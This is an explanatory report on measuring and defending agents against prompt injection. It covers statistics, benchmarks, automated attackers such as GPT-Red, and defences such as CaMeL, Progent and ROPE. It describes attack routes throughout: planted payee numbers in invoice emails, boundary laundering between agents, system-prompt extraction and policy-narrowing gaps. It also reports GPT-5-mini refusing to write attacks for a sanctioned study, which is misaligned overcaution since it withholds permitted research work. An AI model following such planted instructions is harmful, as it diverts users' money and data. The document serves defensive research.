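An attack on a language model that fails in one test may still have a 0.1% chance of working. Testers can measure that chance before they have seen a harmful result in normal use, which they can't do with an ordinary crash test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls it the elicitation probability and estimates it by sampling many answers to the same prompt, or by reading off the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer.

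Their forecast uses the ten prompts with the highest probabilities. In most cases, the highest probability, p, rises with the number of prompts so that −ln p shrinks by about the same factor with each tenfold increase. Suppose the best of 100 attacks on the accounts assistant works 0.1% of the time and the best of 1,000 works 0.5% of the time. Then −ln p falls from 6.9 to 5.3, a factor of about 0.77. Applying the same factor to further tenfold increases gives a forecast of 1.7% for the best of 10,000 attacks and 4.4% for the best of 100,000.

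Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. That is impressive for a forecast covering 100 times as many prompts, but an error of that size matters to a firm, because a forecast of 0.5% could mean a true value anywhere from 0.05% to 5%. Across all their settings, the forecasts of the highest probability were too low 34% of the time.

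The method assumes that the test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt, though Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may. It also needs near misses. A model's tendency to obey a planted instruction can grow gradually from one email to the next, but the faulty account check produces no near misses. It blocks every payment to a wrong account until an accented name appears, and then approves that payment every time.

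### Showing a rate of one in a million

For a target ASR of one in a million, the rule of three requires three million clean independent trials. Such a low target is reasonable. If 10,000 firms use the same runtime and each faces 100 attacks a year, it still allows about one theft a year across all of them.

Computing costs are no longer the main obstacle. At the price of the original AgentDojo tests on GPT-4o, three million runs would cost around $167,000, which a large developer could afford. Finding three million independent attacks would be much harder. Even the competition behind *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* produced only 1.8 million attempts, many of which must have been revisions of one another. If the attacks came in groups of 30, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the developer would need more than 46 million runs, based on about 1.5 million templates.

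Safety engineers reached similar conclusions about conventional software decades ago. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered systems such as aircraft controls, for which the permitted failure rate may be one failure per billion hours. Demonstrating that rate by the rule of three requires three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340 years on 1,000 machines.

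Butler and Finelli also examined whether engineers could avoid such long tests by combining several less reliable parts. Multiplying the parts' failure rates is valid only if the parts fail independently, and they argue that engineers can't establish that without testing on an infeasible scale. Suppose the firm shows that its email filter misses at most 1% of attacks and that its account check fails at most 1% of the time. Each claim needs only 300 clean trials, and multiplying the two rates gives one in 10,000, but an attacker will look for an email that defeats both parts at once.

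Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, approached the problem by asking what a clean record should lead people to expect next. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, a system that has run for some time without failing has only about an even chance of running for the same time again without failing. For separate trials, the chance that the next k are clean after n clean ones is

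(n + 1) / (n + k + 1)

After resisting all 600 attacks, the assistant has a 50% chance of resisting another 600 and an 86% chance of resisting another 100. The resulting 14% risk of theft in 100 attempts is lower than the earlier 39%, which assumed the highest failure rate consistent with the test. But the chance of resisting the next three million attacks is only 0.02%, so the 600 tests alone don't justify believing that the assistant fails once in a million attacks.

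### The targets in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the main international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting down a chemical plant. It defines four safety integrity levels, of which level 4 is the strictest. For a function that the plant needs at most once a year, the standard limits the chance of a dangerous failure each time it's needed. For a function used more often or continuously, it limits dangerous failures per hour. The test lengths in this table come from applying the rule of three to the highest rate the standard permits at each level.

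| Level | Permitted failure rate each time it's needed | Clean trials required | Permitted failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 (34 years) |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million (340 years) |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million (34,000 years) |

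The firm's bound of 0.5% would put the assistant at level 2 if the 600 clean attacks were independent, but allowing for the 20 templates lowers that to level 1. Even level 1 is generous, because the limits in the second column are for functions needed at most once a year, and the assistant reads outside email every day. If one attack arrives each week, an ASR of 0.5% means about three thefts per 100,000 hours, which is too many for level 1. At that rate, the firm would need about 1,800 clean independent trials to support level 1 and about 1.8 million to support level 4.

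The comparison shows how far a typical benchmark is from the evidence such targets would require, but it doesn't justify assigning the assistant a level. The standard relies largely on requirements for how engineers design and check software, because design faults don't occur at random the way failures from wear do. Attacks are even less random, since a fraudster who finds one that works can send it again the same afternoon. The weekly rate in the calculation would then no longer apply.

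## How can a benchmark be kept informative?

A fixed set of attacks becomes less informative as developers learn to defend against it, and for AI agents this can take only months. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI replayed human-written attacks from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena of late 2025 against its model GPT-5.6. None worked, though the judge wrongly counted one as a success. A newer set, with attacks from two competitions in the first four months of 2026, was much harder. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the same model, averaged 27.0% across scenarios. The two tests count success differently, but the older one alone would not have revealed this weakness.

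There are several ways to keep a benchmark fresh, and each has a cost.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden attacks and a private leaderboard | Developers train on the test | Outsiders can't check the attacks or the scoring |
| Recurring competitions | Attacks go out of date | Scores from different rounds aren't comparable |
| Attacks generated for each system | Fixed attacks ignore the defence under test | The score depends on the attacker's skill |
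| Attack families held out of development | The test resembles the training data | The developer gives up useful training data |
| Paid human attackers | Automated attackers miss some ideas | Money, and results that vary with who takes part |
| Scoring by distinct strategies | One trick, reworded, fills the test | Somebody must decide which attacks are the same |

### Who gets to see the attacks

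Gray Swan's two benchmarks show how an owner can divide access. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* announced a plan to publish the test cases for the first, ART, alongside a private leaderboard that later competitions would update. The stated aim was to prevent overfitting and misuse. Dziemian and colleagues set out a more detailed policy for the second, the Arena.

| Material | Who can use it |
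|---|---|
| Test software, without the attack texts | Everyone |
| 95 attacks that worked on a Qwen model but on no closed model | Everyone |
| Attacks on a partner developer's own models and on open-weight models | That developer |
| Full competition data | The UK AI Security Institute and the US centre CAISI |
| The fixed set of 2,679 attacks | Gray Swan, which offers to test models on request |

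Partner developers receive the attacks to help them make their models more robust, but the fixed set is a sample of the same attacks. If a partner trains on its share, its later score on that part of the set is less informative, while a developer outside the partnership has seen none of the hidden attacks. A table of results should therefore state which developers had access to which attacks.

Keeping the attacks secret is also hard. To test a closed model, the tester normally has to send the attack texts to the developer's servers, where they may end up in logs. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping them, but an outsider can't easily confirm that the developer complied.

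Secrecy also stops outsiders from finding mistakes in the test, such as an impossible scenario or a judge that accepts loopholes. The two government institutes could check the Arena, since they have the full data. Before testing begins, a benchmark owner without such a partner could publish a cryptographic hash of the attack set, a short string that would change if anyone altered an attack. When the owner later retires the attacks and publishes them, anyone can use the hash to confirm that the test used those attacks.

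### Did the later rounds take place?

Dziemian and colleagues said they would "endeavor to deliver quarterly updates" through further competitions, and at least two more rounds took place. The 1,810 attacks in OpenAI's card come from arenas held in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, and they cover agents that write code, call tools or operate a computer. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, resisted these attacks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimated chance of at least one attack succeeding against Astra within 15 attempts was 8.5%.

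ART seems to have been less well maintained. Dziemian and colleagues list it among the benchmarks without updates in their comparison of agent benchmarks. Its organisers moved on to the Arena instead. The Arena has different scenarios and rules for success, so its results don't extend ART's.

Even rounds with identical rules would differ, because the participants change. In the Arena, a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. If some of them skip the next round, every model may look safer without having changed.

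### How good are automated attackers?

An automated attacker can be run at any time against each new version of a system, but its results depend heavily on the model that writes the attacks. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* tested this on 80 pairs of tasks from AgentDojo. It used TAP, a search method in which one language model proposes attacks, another grades them and the program develops the most promising. TAP either wrote a separate attack for each pair or searched for one wording that would work for many.

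| Target | Type of attack | ASR with GPT-5-mini as attacker | ASR with GPT-5 as attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Separate for each pair | 36.6% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | One wording for many tasks | 10.7% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 | Separate for each pair | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5 | One wording for many tasks | 0.4% | 4.7% |

In the last row, the attack success rate (ASR) was almost twelve times higher with the stronger attacker than with GPT-5-mini, against the same target and with the same search method. A developer who used GPT-5-mini would have reported a far safer agent. GPT-5-mini's own safety training may partly explain its weaker results. It often refused to write attacks, and 37% of its results were empty attacks until the researchers changed its instructions and scoring, which cut the share to 2%. It also sometimes wrote attacks that warned the target not to trust them.

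An automated attacker can also fail in unfamiliar settings. The researchers developed the general attacks on three of AgentDojo's suites and kept the travel suite for a final test, where the attacks never worked against GPT-5. A firm that ran such an attacker on a new kind of task and saw no successes would learn little from the result.

That study included no human attackers, but OpenAI made a direct comparison when it built GPT-Red, a model trained to attack other models. GPT-Red was trained by self-play. It earned a reward when an attack succeeded, and the models it attacked earned a reward for resisting and finishing the user's task. In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so OpenAI used many defenders with different weaknesses. The training took about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production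 model.

Wallace and colleagues compared human and model attackers on scenarios from the Arena. They removed the human-written attacks and had models write replacements, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, roughly matched the human attackers with a single attempt and no access to the target. It did better when it could test its ideas on the target first. GPT-Red did best, well ahead of the human attackers.

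This is a large advance on 2025, when Nasr and colleagues' automated search broke fewer scenarios than a crowd of human attackers. The comparison favours GPT-Red in some ways. It can query its target repeatedly, and its tools can show the probability the target assigned to each token. The Arena's contestants saw only the agent's behaviour and divided their time among 13 anonymous models. They also could not choose the scenarios, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss. Automated attackers can now replace people in much of the work of writing attacks for a given entry point, but there is much less evidence that they can find an entry point that the benchmark's builder forgot.

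### What paid attackers cost

Many firms can afford to hire people to attack their agents. For *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of a defence that shows outside text to the model as an image, seven experts from a specialist company spent 144 hours attacking agents for about $20,000. They submitted 2,894 attack strategies, of which 386 worked on at least one model, at an average cost of about $52 per successful strategy.

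The Arena was much cheaper by this measure, at less than $5 in prizes per successful attack ($40,000 for 8,648 attacks). That figure excludes the organisers' costs and the time of contestants who won little or nothing. A firm can also hire experts to test its own runtime in the week before a release, whereas a public competition tests whatever its organisers choose.

### A platform for generating attacks

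*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines an automated attacker with a large test environment. DTap simulates more than 50 services, including Gmail, PayPal and Slack, with tools that copy the real ones. Testers can reset each service to a chosen state, so they can repeat an attack exactly or give two agents the same starting point.

The attacker receives a harmful goal and a program that checks whether the goal was reached. It can plant material in the user's prompt, a tool's description, a package of instructions that the agent loads, or the data in a service. It can also combine these, for instance by planting several entries that each look harmless but together lead to a transfer of money. After a failure, another model examines the run and suggests what to change. For example, if the planted text never reached the agent, the attacker may try a different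 entry point.

DTap's published benchmark has 3,876 attack tasks and 2,806 harmless ones, but its attacks are fixed. Chen and colleagues let the attacker revise each attack up to ten times against a stand-in agent, such as OpenAI's Agents SDK running GPT-5.1. They then kept the attacks that worked and used them unchanged on every other agent.

The choice of stand-in can affect the results. Indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-5.2 in 46.7% of tasks when it ran in the Agents SDK, but in 35.6% in OpenClaw. OpenClaw may be the safer runtime, or the attacks may work better in the Agents SDK because it was used in developing them. A tester could find out by running the attacker afresh against each runtime, which the platform allows.

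Building all this took 17 specialists about 16,000 hours over 20 months, plus $120,000 in model costs. Few firms could do the same for one product, but firms can reuse the open-source platform.

### Attacks kept out of training

A developer can also test whether a defence generalises by developing it without some kinds of attack and then testing it on them. When OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, it left out one dataset from each broad area, such as web search, and the whole area of agentic coding. It also trained on the weaker half of a set of attacks and saved the stronger half for testing. Wallace and colleagues report that the model resisted more than 50% of attacks in every held-out group, and 89% in one. The training carried over to some extent, but between about a tenth and a half of these deliberately difficult attacks still worked.

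This kind of test is hard to repeat. Once the developer knows that its model is weak at agentic coding, it has good reason to train on those attacks, and then needs something else to hold out. Leaving a known weakness in a payment assistant to keep the test clean would be irresponsible. The developer can measure the result, train on the held-out attacks before release, and report that the score is for the version tested before this training.

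The held-out material also has to differ enough from the training material. A prompt that applies a familiar attack strategy to a new subject doesn't test resistance to new strategies. For GPT-6 Astra's jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker whose output it had not used in training. This comes closer to testing unfamiliar strategies, although two automated attackers may still find the same ones.

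### Counting strategies as well as successes

A benchmark can add hundreds of attacks without adding a new strategy. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a single attack template that an attacker can reuse by changing only the harmful task. It made agents running Gemini 1.5 Flash break their rules in 58% of scenarios, or about 25 of ART's 44, and those running Llama 3.3 70B in 33%. A developer who blocked that template might greatly improve an agent's score while leaving the agent vulnerable to other strategies.

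Counting strategies requires a rule for when two attacks are the same. ART groups attacks by the similarity of their text, which could count a thoroughly reworded attack as new. PIPETTE compares descriptions of how the attacks work, but relies on a language model's judgement. Either method is useful if the benchmark's owner applies it consistently and publishes some example groups.

A benchmark also needs a separate figure for breadth across scenarios. In the TAP experiments on GPT-5, the separate attacks and the general attacks had almost the same ASR, at 4.5% and 4.7%. Over four independent searches, however, the general attacks broke 30% of the task pairs at least once, compared with about 14% for the separate attacks, though they worked less reliably on the pairs they broke.

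### What developers' system cards report

AI developers publish prompt-injection results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, but their tests differ in almost every respect that matters for a comparison. The table's figures for Claude Fable 5 come from a summary of the June card by Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency.

| Model | Attacker | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
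| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, indirect injection | Average per query | Resisted 99.79%, up from 96.23% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, direct injection | Not a fixed number per scenario | Resisted 99.99% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Fixed attacks from Gray Swan's 2026 arenas | 15 per scenario | ASR 8.5%, against 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Claude Fable 5 | Adaptive attacks on coding agents | 200 per scenario | ASR 0.41%, against 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8 |

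OpenAI's internal and external results suggest different amounts of progress. The failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of 18, on GPT-Red's indirect attacks, and by a factor of about three on Gray Swan's attacks. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, so Astra may be especially well prepared for that attacker. The different ways of counting attempts could also explain part of the gap, and Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. The external figure is probably the better guide for a firm worried about human fraudsters.

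The headline figure of 0.41% for Fable 5 could be either the success rate of each attempt or the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded within 200 attempts, and the difference is large. If it is the rate per attempt, and attempts are independent, an attacker with 200 attempts has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. The agent is far more secure if the figure is the share of scenarios.

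The GPT-Red results depend on OpenAI's internal attacker, so outsiders can't reproduce them. Gray Swan's benchmarks are a better basis for comparison because several developers use them. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest ASR yet seen on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. But Gray Swan has produced several sets of attacks, so two results are comparable only if they used the same set, number of attempts and safeguards.

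Comparing results over time is difficult even within one company. OpenAI has retired two older prompt-injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them, and Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 5 partly with a new benchmark. Models can also change while keeping the same name. OpenAI warns that its figures for older models may come from versions later than the original releases, and its *Deployment safety* page lists two updates in October 2026 that cover GPT-6 Luna.

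### Commercial interests

The organisations that build these benchmarks often have a stake in the results. The UK AI Security Institute and AI developers sponsored the Arena. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped to design its scenarios, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 ranked as the most robust model, and the most vulnerable came from Google, which has no author on the paper.

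This isn't evidence that anyone rigged the results. Contestants saw the models under random names, and programs checked for the harmful action in 39 of the 41 scenarios. The choice of scenarios is harder to protect, because a developer that helps choose them can steer the test away from its own models' weak points, even without meaning to.

Gray Swan also makes red-teaming tools, so it benefits when developers worry about attacks, and it depends on the cooperation of the companies it ranks. Several DTap authors work at Virtue AI, an AI-security company. In the GPT-Red tests, OpenAI supplied both the attacker and the defender and ran the evaluation. Benchmark owners should disclose such ties and give disputed cases to someone without a product to sell. ART handled disputes this way, letting contestants appeal to experts at the government institutes.

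### Linking one round to the next

If every round uses new attacks, the score could change because the system changed or because the test did. The owner can separate the two by keeping some old attacks unchanged and hidden from developers, then rerunning them in the next round. Suppose the building firm tests its accounts assistant in spring and autumn. In autumn, it adds 400 new attacks to 400 kept from spring and runs both versions of the assistant on both sets.

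| | ASR on the 400 frozen attacks | ASR on the 400 new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spring version | 10% | 25% |
| Autumn version | 5% | 15% |

The autumn version did better than the spring version on both sets of attacks. Comparing only the spring result of 10% with the autumn result of 15% would wrongly suggest that the assistant had got worse, because the new attacks were harder. If the model's developer has withdrawn the spring version, the firm can't test it on the new attacks to get the 25% figure, but it can still see an improvement from 10% to 5% on the frozen attacks.

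The link works only if the judge, the tools and the number of attempts also stay the same. The frozen attacks must also still be able to succeed. Those from the 2025 Arena could no longer distinguish GPT-5.6 from a better model, because GPT-5.6 already resists them all. The owner therefore needs to replace part of the subset in each round, keeping every attack for at least two rounds. It should report results for the frozen and new attacks separately, since an average would hide both changes.

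### What to report with a score

A reader can interpret a new result, and compare it with an earlier one, if the tester states:

- **Version tested:** the model, runtime, filters and permission rules, with dates, and any safeguards that were off.
- **Threat model:** what the attacker wants, knows and can change. For the accounts assistant, this could be an outsider who can send email and knows the £5,000 approval limit.
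- **Attempts:** how many the attacker gets per scenario, and whether the ASR is per attempt or per scenario.
- **Attacker budget:** the people or model behind the attacks, their hours or queries, and the feedback they received.
- **Utility:** the share of genuine invoices paid correctly, with and without an attack.
- **Spread across scenarios:** how many scenarios failed, the ASR in the worst one, and the number of distinct strategies that worked.
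- **Failures found:** each successful attack by family, the harm it caused, and whether a fix has passed a retest.

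## What other evidence does a safety-critical runtime need?

A benchmark shows only how a system behaved under attacks that somebody tried. A firm can also argue from the system's design. Suppose only one program can send orders to the bank, and it blocks every payee missing from the supplier database. Then nobody has to predict what a fraudster's email will say, but the firm has to show that the program works, that nothing can bypass it and that the database is correct. An attack success rate (ASR) is poor evidence for any of these claims. Code review, tests of the rules and records from real use are better.

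### A check that nothing can bypass

Security engineers call such a program a reference monitor. In a 1972 report for the US Air Force, James Anderson set three requirements for one. The system must invoke the monitor every time a program tries to use a protected resource. Those the monitor restrains must not be able to tamper with it. And it must be small enough for engineers to analyse and test completely.

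In the building firm, only the monitor should hold the bank credentials, so that neither the model nor a plug-in can pay anyone directly. The accounts assistant must not be able to change the monitor's rules or the supplier records those rules use. The monitor's code should do little more than compare an account number with the database and an amount with a limit. A guardrail that is itself a language model can't meet Anderson's size requirement, however well it scores, because nobody can verify how it responds to every input.

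Complete mediation is the requirement that the monitor always runs. Tallam extends it to every stage of an agent's work, with seven checkpoints from forming a plan to writing the log. The design also fails closed, meaning an action goes ahead only if every relevant control confirms it. In Tallam's partial implementation, a decision took less than ten microseconds, so speed is no reason to leave calls unchecked.

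### The timber invoice in CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) applies these ideas to prompt injection. It separates the model that decides what to do from the model that reads outside text, an arrangement that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. In *CaMeLoT* (2026), Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues describe how the parts fit together. The accounts assistant would handle the timber invoice like this:

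1. The bookkeeper asks the assistant to pay the timber supplier's latest invoice. A planning model reads the request and the tool descriptions, but no emails.
2. The planning model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program finds the invoice, extracts the amount, looks up the supplier's account in the database and makes the payment.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email thread, where a fraudster has planted a new account number and an instruction to use it.
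4. A second model reads the thread and extracts the amount. This quarantined model has no tools. The planted text may trick it into returning a wrong value, but can't make it pay anyone.
5. The interpreter stores the amount with a tag that records where it came from and who may read it. Any value calculated from the amount inherits the tag.
6. Before the payment, the interpreter runs the firm's policy on the proposed call and its tagged values. The account number came from the supplier database, so the call passes and the supplier gets the money.

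The theft fails even though no component identified it as an attack. But suppose the planning model had written a worse program that takes the account number from the invoice. The quarantined model could return the fraudster's number, and the program would pass it to the payment tool. Separating the two models wouldn't help, because the program would still be following the steps that the planning model wrote. The policy would stop the payment, because the tag shows that the payee came from an outside email.

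Researchers sometimes test CaMeL without policies, which leaves only its protection of the sequence of steps. In that setup, the worse program would pay the fraudster.

The policy needs to be written with some care. One example rule from Nikolaou and colleagues forbids a payment if untrusted data has influenced either the recipient or the amount. That rule would also block the genuine invoice, because the £4,200 figure came from an email. The firm could instead require the amount to match a purchase order. If it accepted any amount up to £5,000, a fraudster could raise the payment to £4,900, although the money would still go to the timber supplier.

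### Progent and ROPE

CaMeL fixes its program before it reads anything. Two other structural defences, Progent and ROPE, let the agent choose each step as it goes, and they check each call when the agent proposes it.

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a policy is a list of rules about tools and their arguments. For example, a rule might allow payments of up to £5,000 to listed accounts. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that decides logical formulas, then checks whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one blocked. If so, the change needs approval. Otherwise it takes effect at once.

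On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though Shi and colleagues had set it to approve every policy expansion automatically. When a person reviewed the policies, the rate was zero. Only 6% of the policy changes were expansions, so the reviewer had little to do after checking the first policy.

But the automatic route has a gap. Suppose the first policy allows payments to any account, because the bookkeeper's request doesn't give an account number. The model then reads the planted number and proposes to allow payments to that account only. The new policy allows fewer calls, so it takes effect without approval, and the fraudster becomes the only permitted payee. This follows from Progent's definition of a narrower policy, although Shi and colleagues don't report testing it. The firm can close the gap by adding a fixed Progent policy, which the model can't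 override, that forbids payments to any account outside the supplier database.

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) instead restricts where a value may come from. It starts with a fixed table of every tool that can change something and every argument that could do harm. For each task, a model called the router reads only the user's request and other trusted information. It then decides whether, for example, a payee must appear in the request, in a message from a sender the user named, or in the user's own records. Before a payment, ordinary code checks that the whole account number appears in a permitted source. The fraudster's number fails this check however the email is worded.

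| Defence | What it settles before reading outside data | What stops the planted account | How the protection can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | The program of steps | A policy on where the payee came from | Nobody wrote the policy |
| Progent | The first list of permitted calls | A rule that lists permitted payees | The first rule is too broad |
| ROPE | The permitted sources for each sensitive value | The number is missing from those sources | The table omits a tool or an argument |

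### What the guarantees leave open

Ma and colleagues prove that a value found only in text that an attacker could write will never reach an argument whose origin ROPE restricts. The proof assumes that the platform correctly identifies who wrote each item, that the user's records stay free of attackers' values, and that the table of tools and arguments is complete. At the building firm, a fraudster could break the first assumption by taking over a supplier's mailbox, or the second by persuading a clerk to update the supplier's bank details. The firm could break the third by installing a plug-in that can make payments and not adding it to the table.

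Even if all three assumptions hold, the proof doesn't show that the assistant chose the right value. A planted email could still lead it to pay a different approved supplier.

In the fixed-attack tests, 51 attacks succeeded against ROPE, and Ma and colleagues sorted them by cause. In 23, the harm was in the agent's message to the user, which recommended a hotel the attacker wanted to promote. In 21, the agent sent harmful content, such as a phishing link, to a permitted recipient. In the other seven, the user had let outside text alone determine a sensitive value. The proof doesn't cover these kinds of harm, so none of the 51 attacks contradicts it. A tester should sort successful attacks this way for any structural defence, because one inside the guarantee means the code is faulty or an assumption is false, while one outside it shows how serious a known gap is.

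Loose policies can do as much damage as a missing check. With Claude Opus 4.8 as its router, ROPE loosened two default rules over 60 tasks and had an ASR of 0.3%. With the cheaper Gemini-3-Flash, it loosened 67 and had an ASR of 5.8%. Ignoring every loosened rule brought the ASR to zero for all the routers tested, but with the cheaper routers, the agent then completed only 15% to 18% of its tasks, compared with 36.7% for the original version with Opus.

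People also make mistakes when they write policies. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that writing Progent's rules by hand is error-prone, even with the checking tools its designers provide. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) warns that a company with hundreds of tools may end up with duplicate and inconsistent policies.

The software that enforces a policy can also be wrong. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies a gap in how CaMeL tracks secrets. If a program changes a variable only when a bank balance is low, CaMeL tags the variable when it changes. When the balance is high, the program skips the change and the variable gets no tag, even though its unchanged value reveals something about the balance. CaMeL has no proof that rules out such leaks. The paper presents a small programming language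 for agents, with a machine-checked proof that its tracking has no gaps of this kind. On AgentDojo's banking suite, the paper's agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

Defences can also stop an agent from completing legitimate tasks. *AutoDojo* found that most of the defences it tested were either insecure or lost considerable utility, and Garby and colleagues report that switching on CaMeL's policies halves its utility on the banking suite. In one test of ROPE without any attack, the user asked the agent to download an electricity bill and pay it. ROPE blocked the payment because the company's account number appeared only in the bill. Across all the tests without attacks, 96 of 411 tasks failed after ROPE had blocked a call. In 83 of those 96, the legitimate value appeared only in text that an attacker could have written.

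For the building firm, this means a person must always confirm a new supplier's account before the first invoice is paid, by phoning a number that didn't come from the invoice, and then add the account to the database. That is sensible for payments anyway, but the assistant would be much less useful to a firm that changes suppliers every week.

### When one agent instructs another

Guarantees that hold for individual agents don't necessarily hold for a system of agents. Suppose the firm splits the assistant into a coordinator, a mail agent and a payments agent, and protects each with CaMeL. The mail agent returns text planted in an invoice, and the coordinator's program copies that text into an instruction to the payments agent. The payments agent treats the instruction as a trusted request from its user, so its planning model reads the planted text.

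Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this "boundary laundering" and demonstrate it with three GPT-5.2 agents. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. An instruction planted in the database made the notification agent also email the summary to an outside address, even though each agent had followed CaMeL's rules. Their solution, Multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately, and its interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

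To test it, they divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attack cases on each of five models.

| Protection | Average ASR over five models |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL for each agent | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

The 0% result comes from a fixed benchmark, with attacks that nobody had adapted to Multi-CaMeL and with no security policies in place. GPT-5.5 had an ASR of 0% even without protection. For each model, the result is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.4% on attacks like these. The design is better evidence than the score because it removes the route that every successful attack on the individually protected agents used. However, Multi-CaMeL's interpreter inherits CaMeL's gap in tracking values, so the current code may not fully provide the design's protection.

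The protection reduces task completion less with stronger models. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent its own CaMeL cut the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 points, and Multi-CaMeL cut it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the corresponding losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

### A check on the way out

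Most of these designs check actions, but application code can also check a model's replies. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Deep, Emmons and colleagues put three secrets, including an authentication token, in a model's system prompt and had an attacker model try to extract them. The attacker wrote ten prompts per round and revised its approach based on the replies, for up to 500 rounds. Both models were Gemini 2.5 Pro with safety filters off.

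Of the nine configurations, one had no defence, and five relied on a single measure such as security instructions or input screening. All five eventually had near-complete leaks. Input screening lasted 39 rounds, and the most durable measure, which put security rules at both ends of the prompt, lasted 277. Only two configurations never leaked, and both had an output filter that blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks on these two configurations, but they describe six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000.

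The scoring method helps explain this result. The scorer counted a leak when a reply contained a secret, the assistant's name or a run of seven words from the system prompt. The filter blocked replies that contained text from the same prompt, so it removed almost exactly what the scorer counted. If the model had spelled out a token letter by letter or encoded it, the filter could have let it through and the scorer would not have counted it. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells AI security testing, and the paper recommends the company's product.

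The ninth configuration combined every defence except the output filter. It leaked in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but the worst leak scored 0.1, whereas a single secret would have scored 0.3. It therefore leaked fragments of the instructions, but no secret that the scorer could detect.

A secret token is easy to check for because the filter has its exact text, although a fraudster might get an encoded token past the filter and decode it later. Account numbers are even easier, because a bank won't pay an encoded one. The payment call has to contain the real number, which the monitor can compare with the database. The firm can't write an equally exact rule to stop the assistant from revealing that a supplier is in financial trouble, since there are too many ways to say so to list.

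### What a gate can enforce

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) sets out the mathematical limits of a gate that decides whether to allow an action before it happens and can't undo it afterwards. One of its examples is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money.

If the gate has exact answers to every question it needs to apply its rules, it can enforce a rule only if each violation happens at a definite point and the gate has enough memory to recognise that point. For example, it can enforce "never pay an account that isn't on record" and "never pay one supplier more than £10,000 in a day" without blocking any action that complies.

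A gate can't enforce the rule "every payment is eventually confirmed", because nobody knows whether a confirmation will follow when the assistant proposes a payment. If the gate allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may stop one that the bank would have confirmed. The firm can instead use a stricter rule that a gate can enforce, such as "make no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed".

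A firm can also check such requirements before a program runs. *CaMeLoT* examines every path through a simplified version of the program that CaMeL's planning model has written. It can verify that every path containing a payment also contains a later request for the bank's confirmation. If a path lacks that request, *CaMeLoT* describes the path to the planning model, which tries to repair the program. The check can't guarantee that the bank will answer, and it sometimes rejects a safe program because of the simplification.

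Other questions, such as whether an email contains personal information or whether an invoice is genuine, have no exact answer and depend on a judgement that may be wrong. Ray uses a classical result in statistics to show that, for a fixed stream of cases, each rate of missed violations has a lowest possible rate of false blocks. No combination of filters that uses the same information can do better. A firm that wants fewer errors of both kinds therefore needs better information, which it may get by, for example, phoning the supplier to check an invoice.

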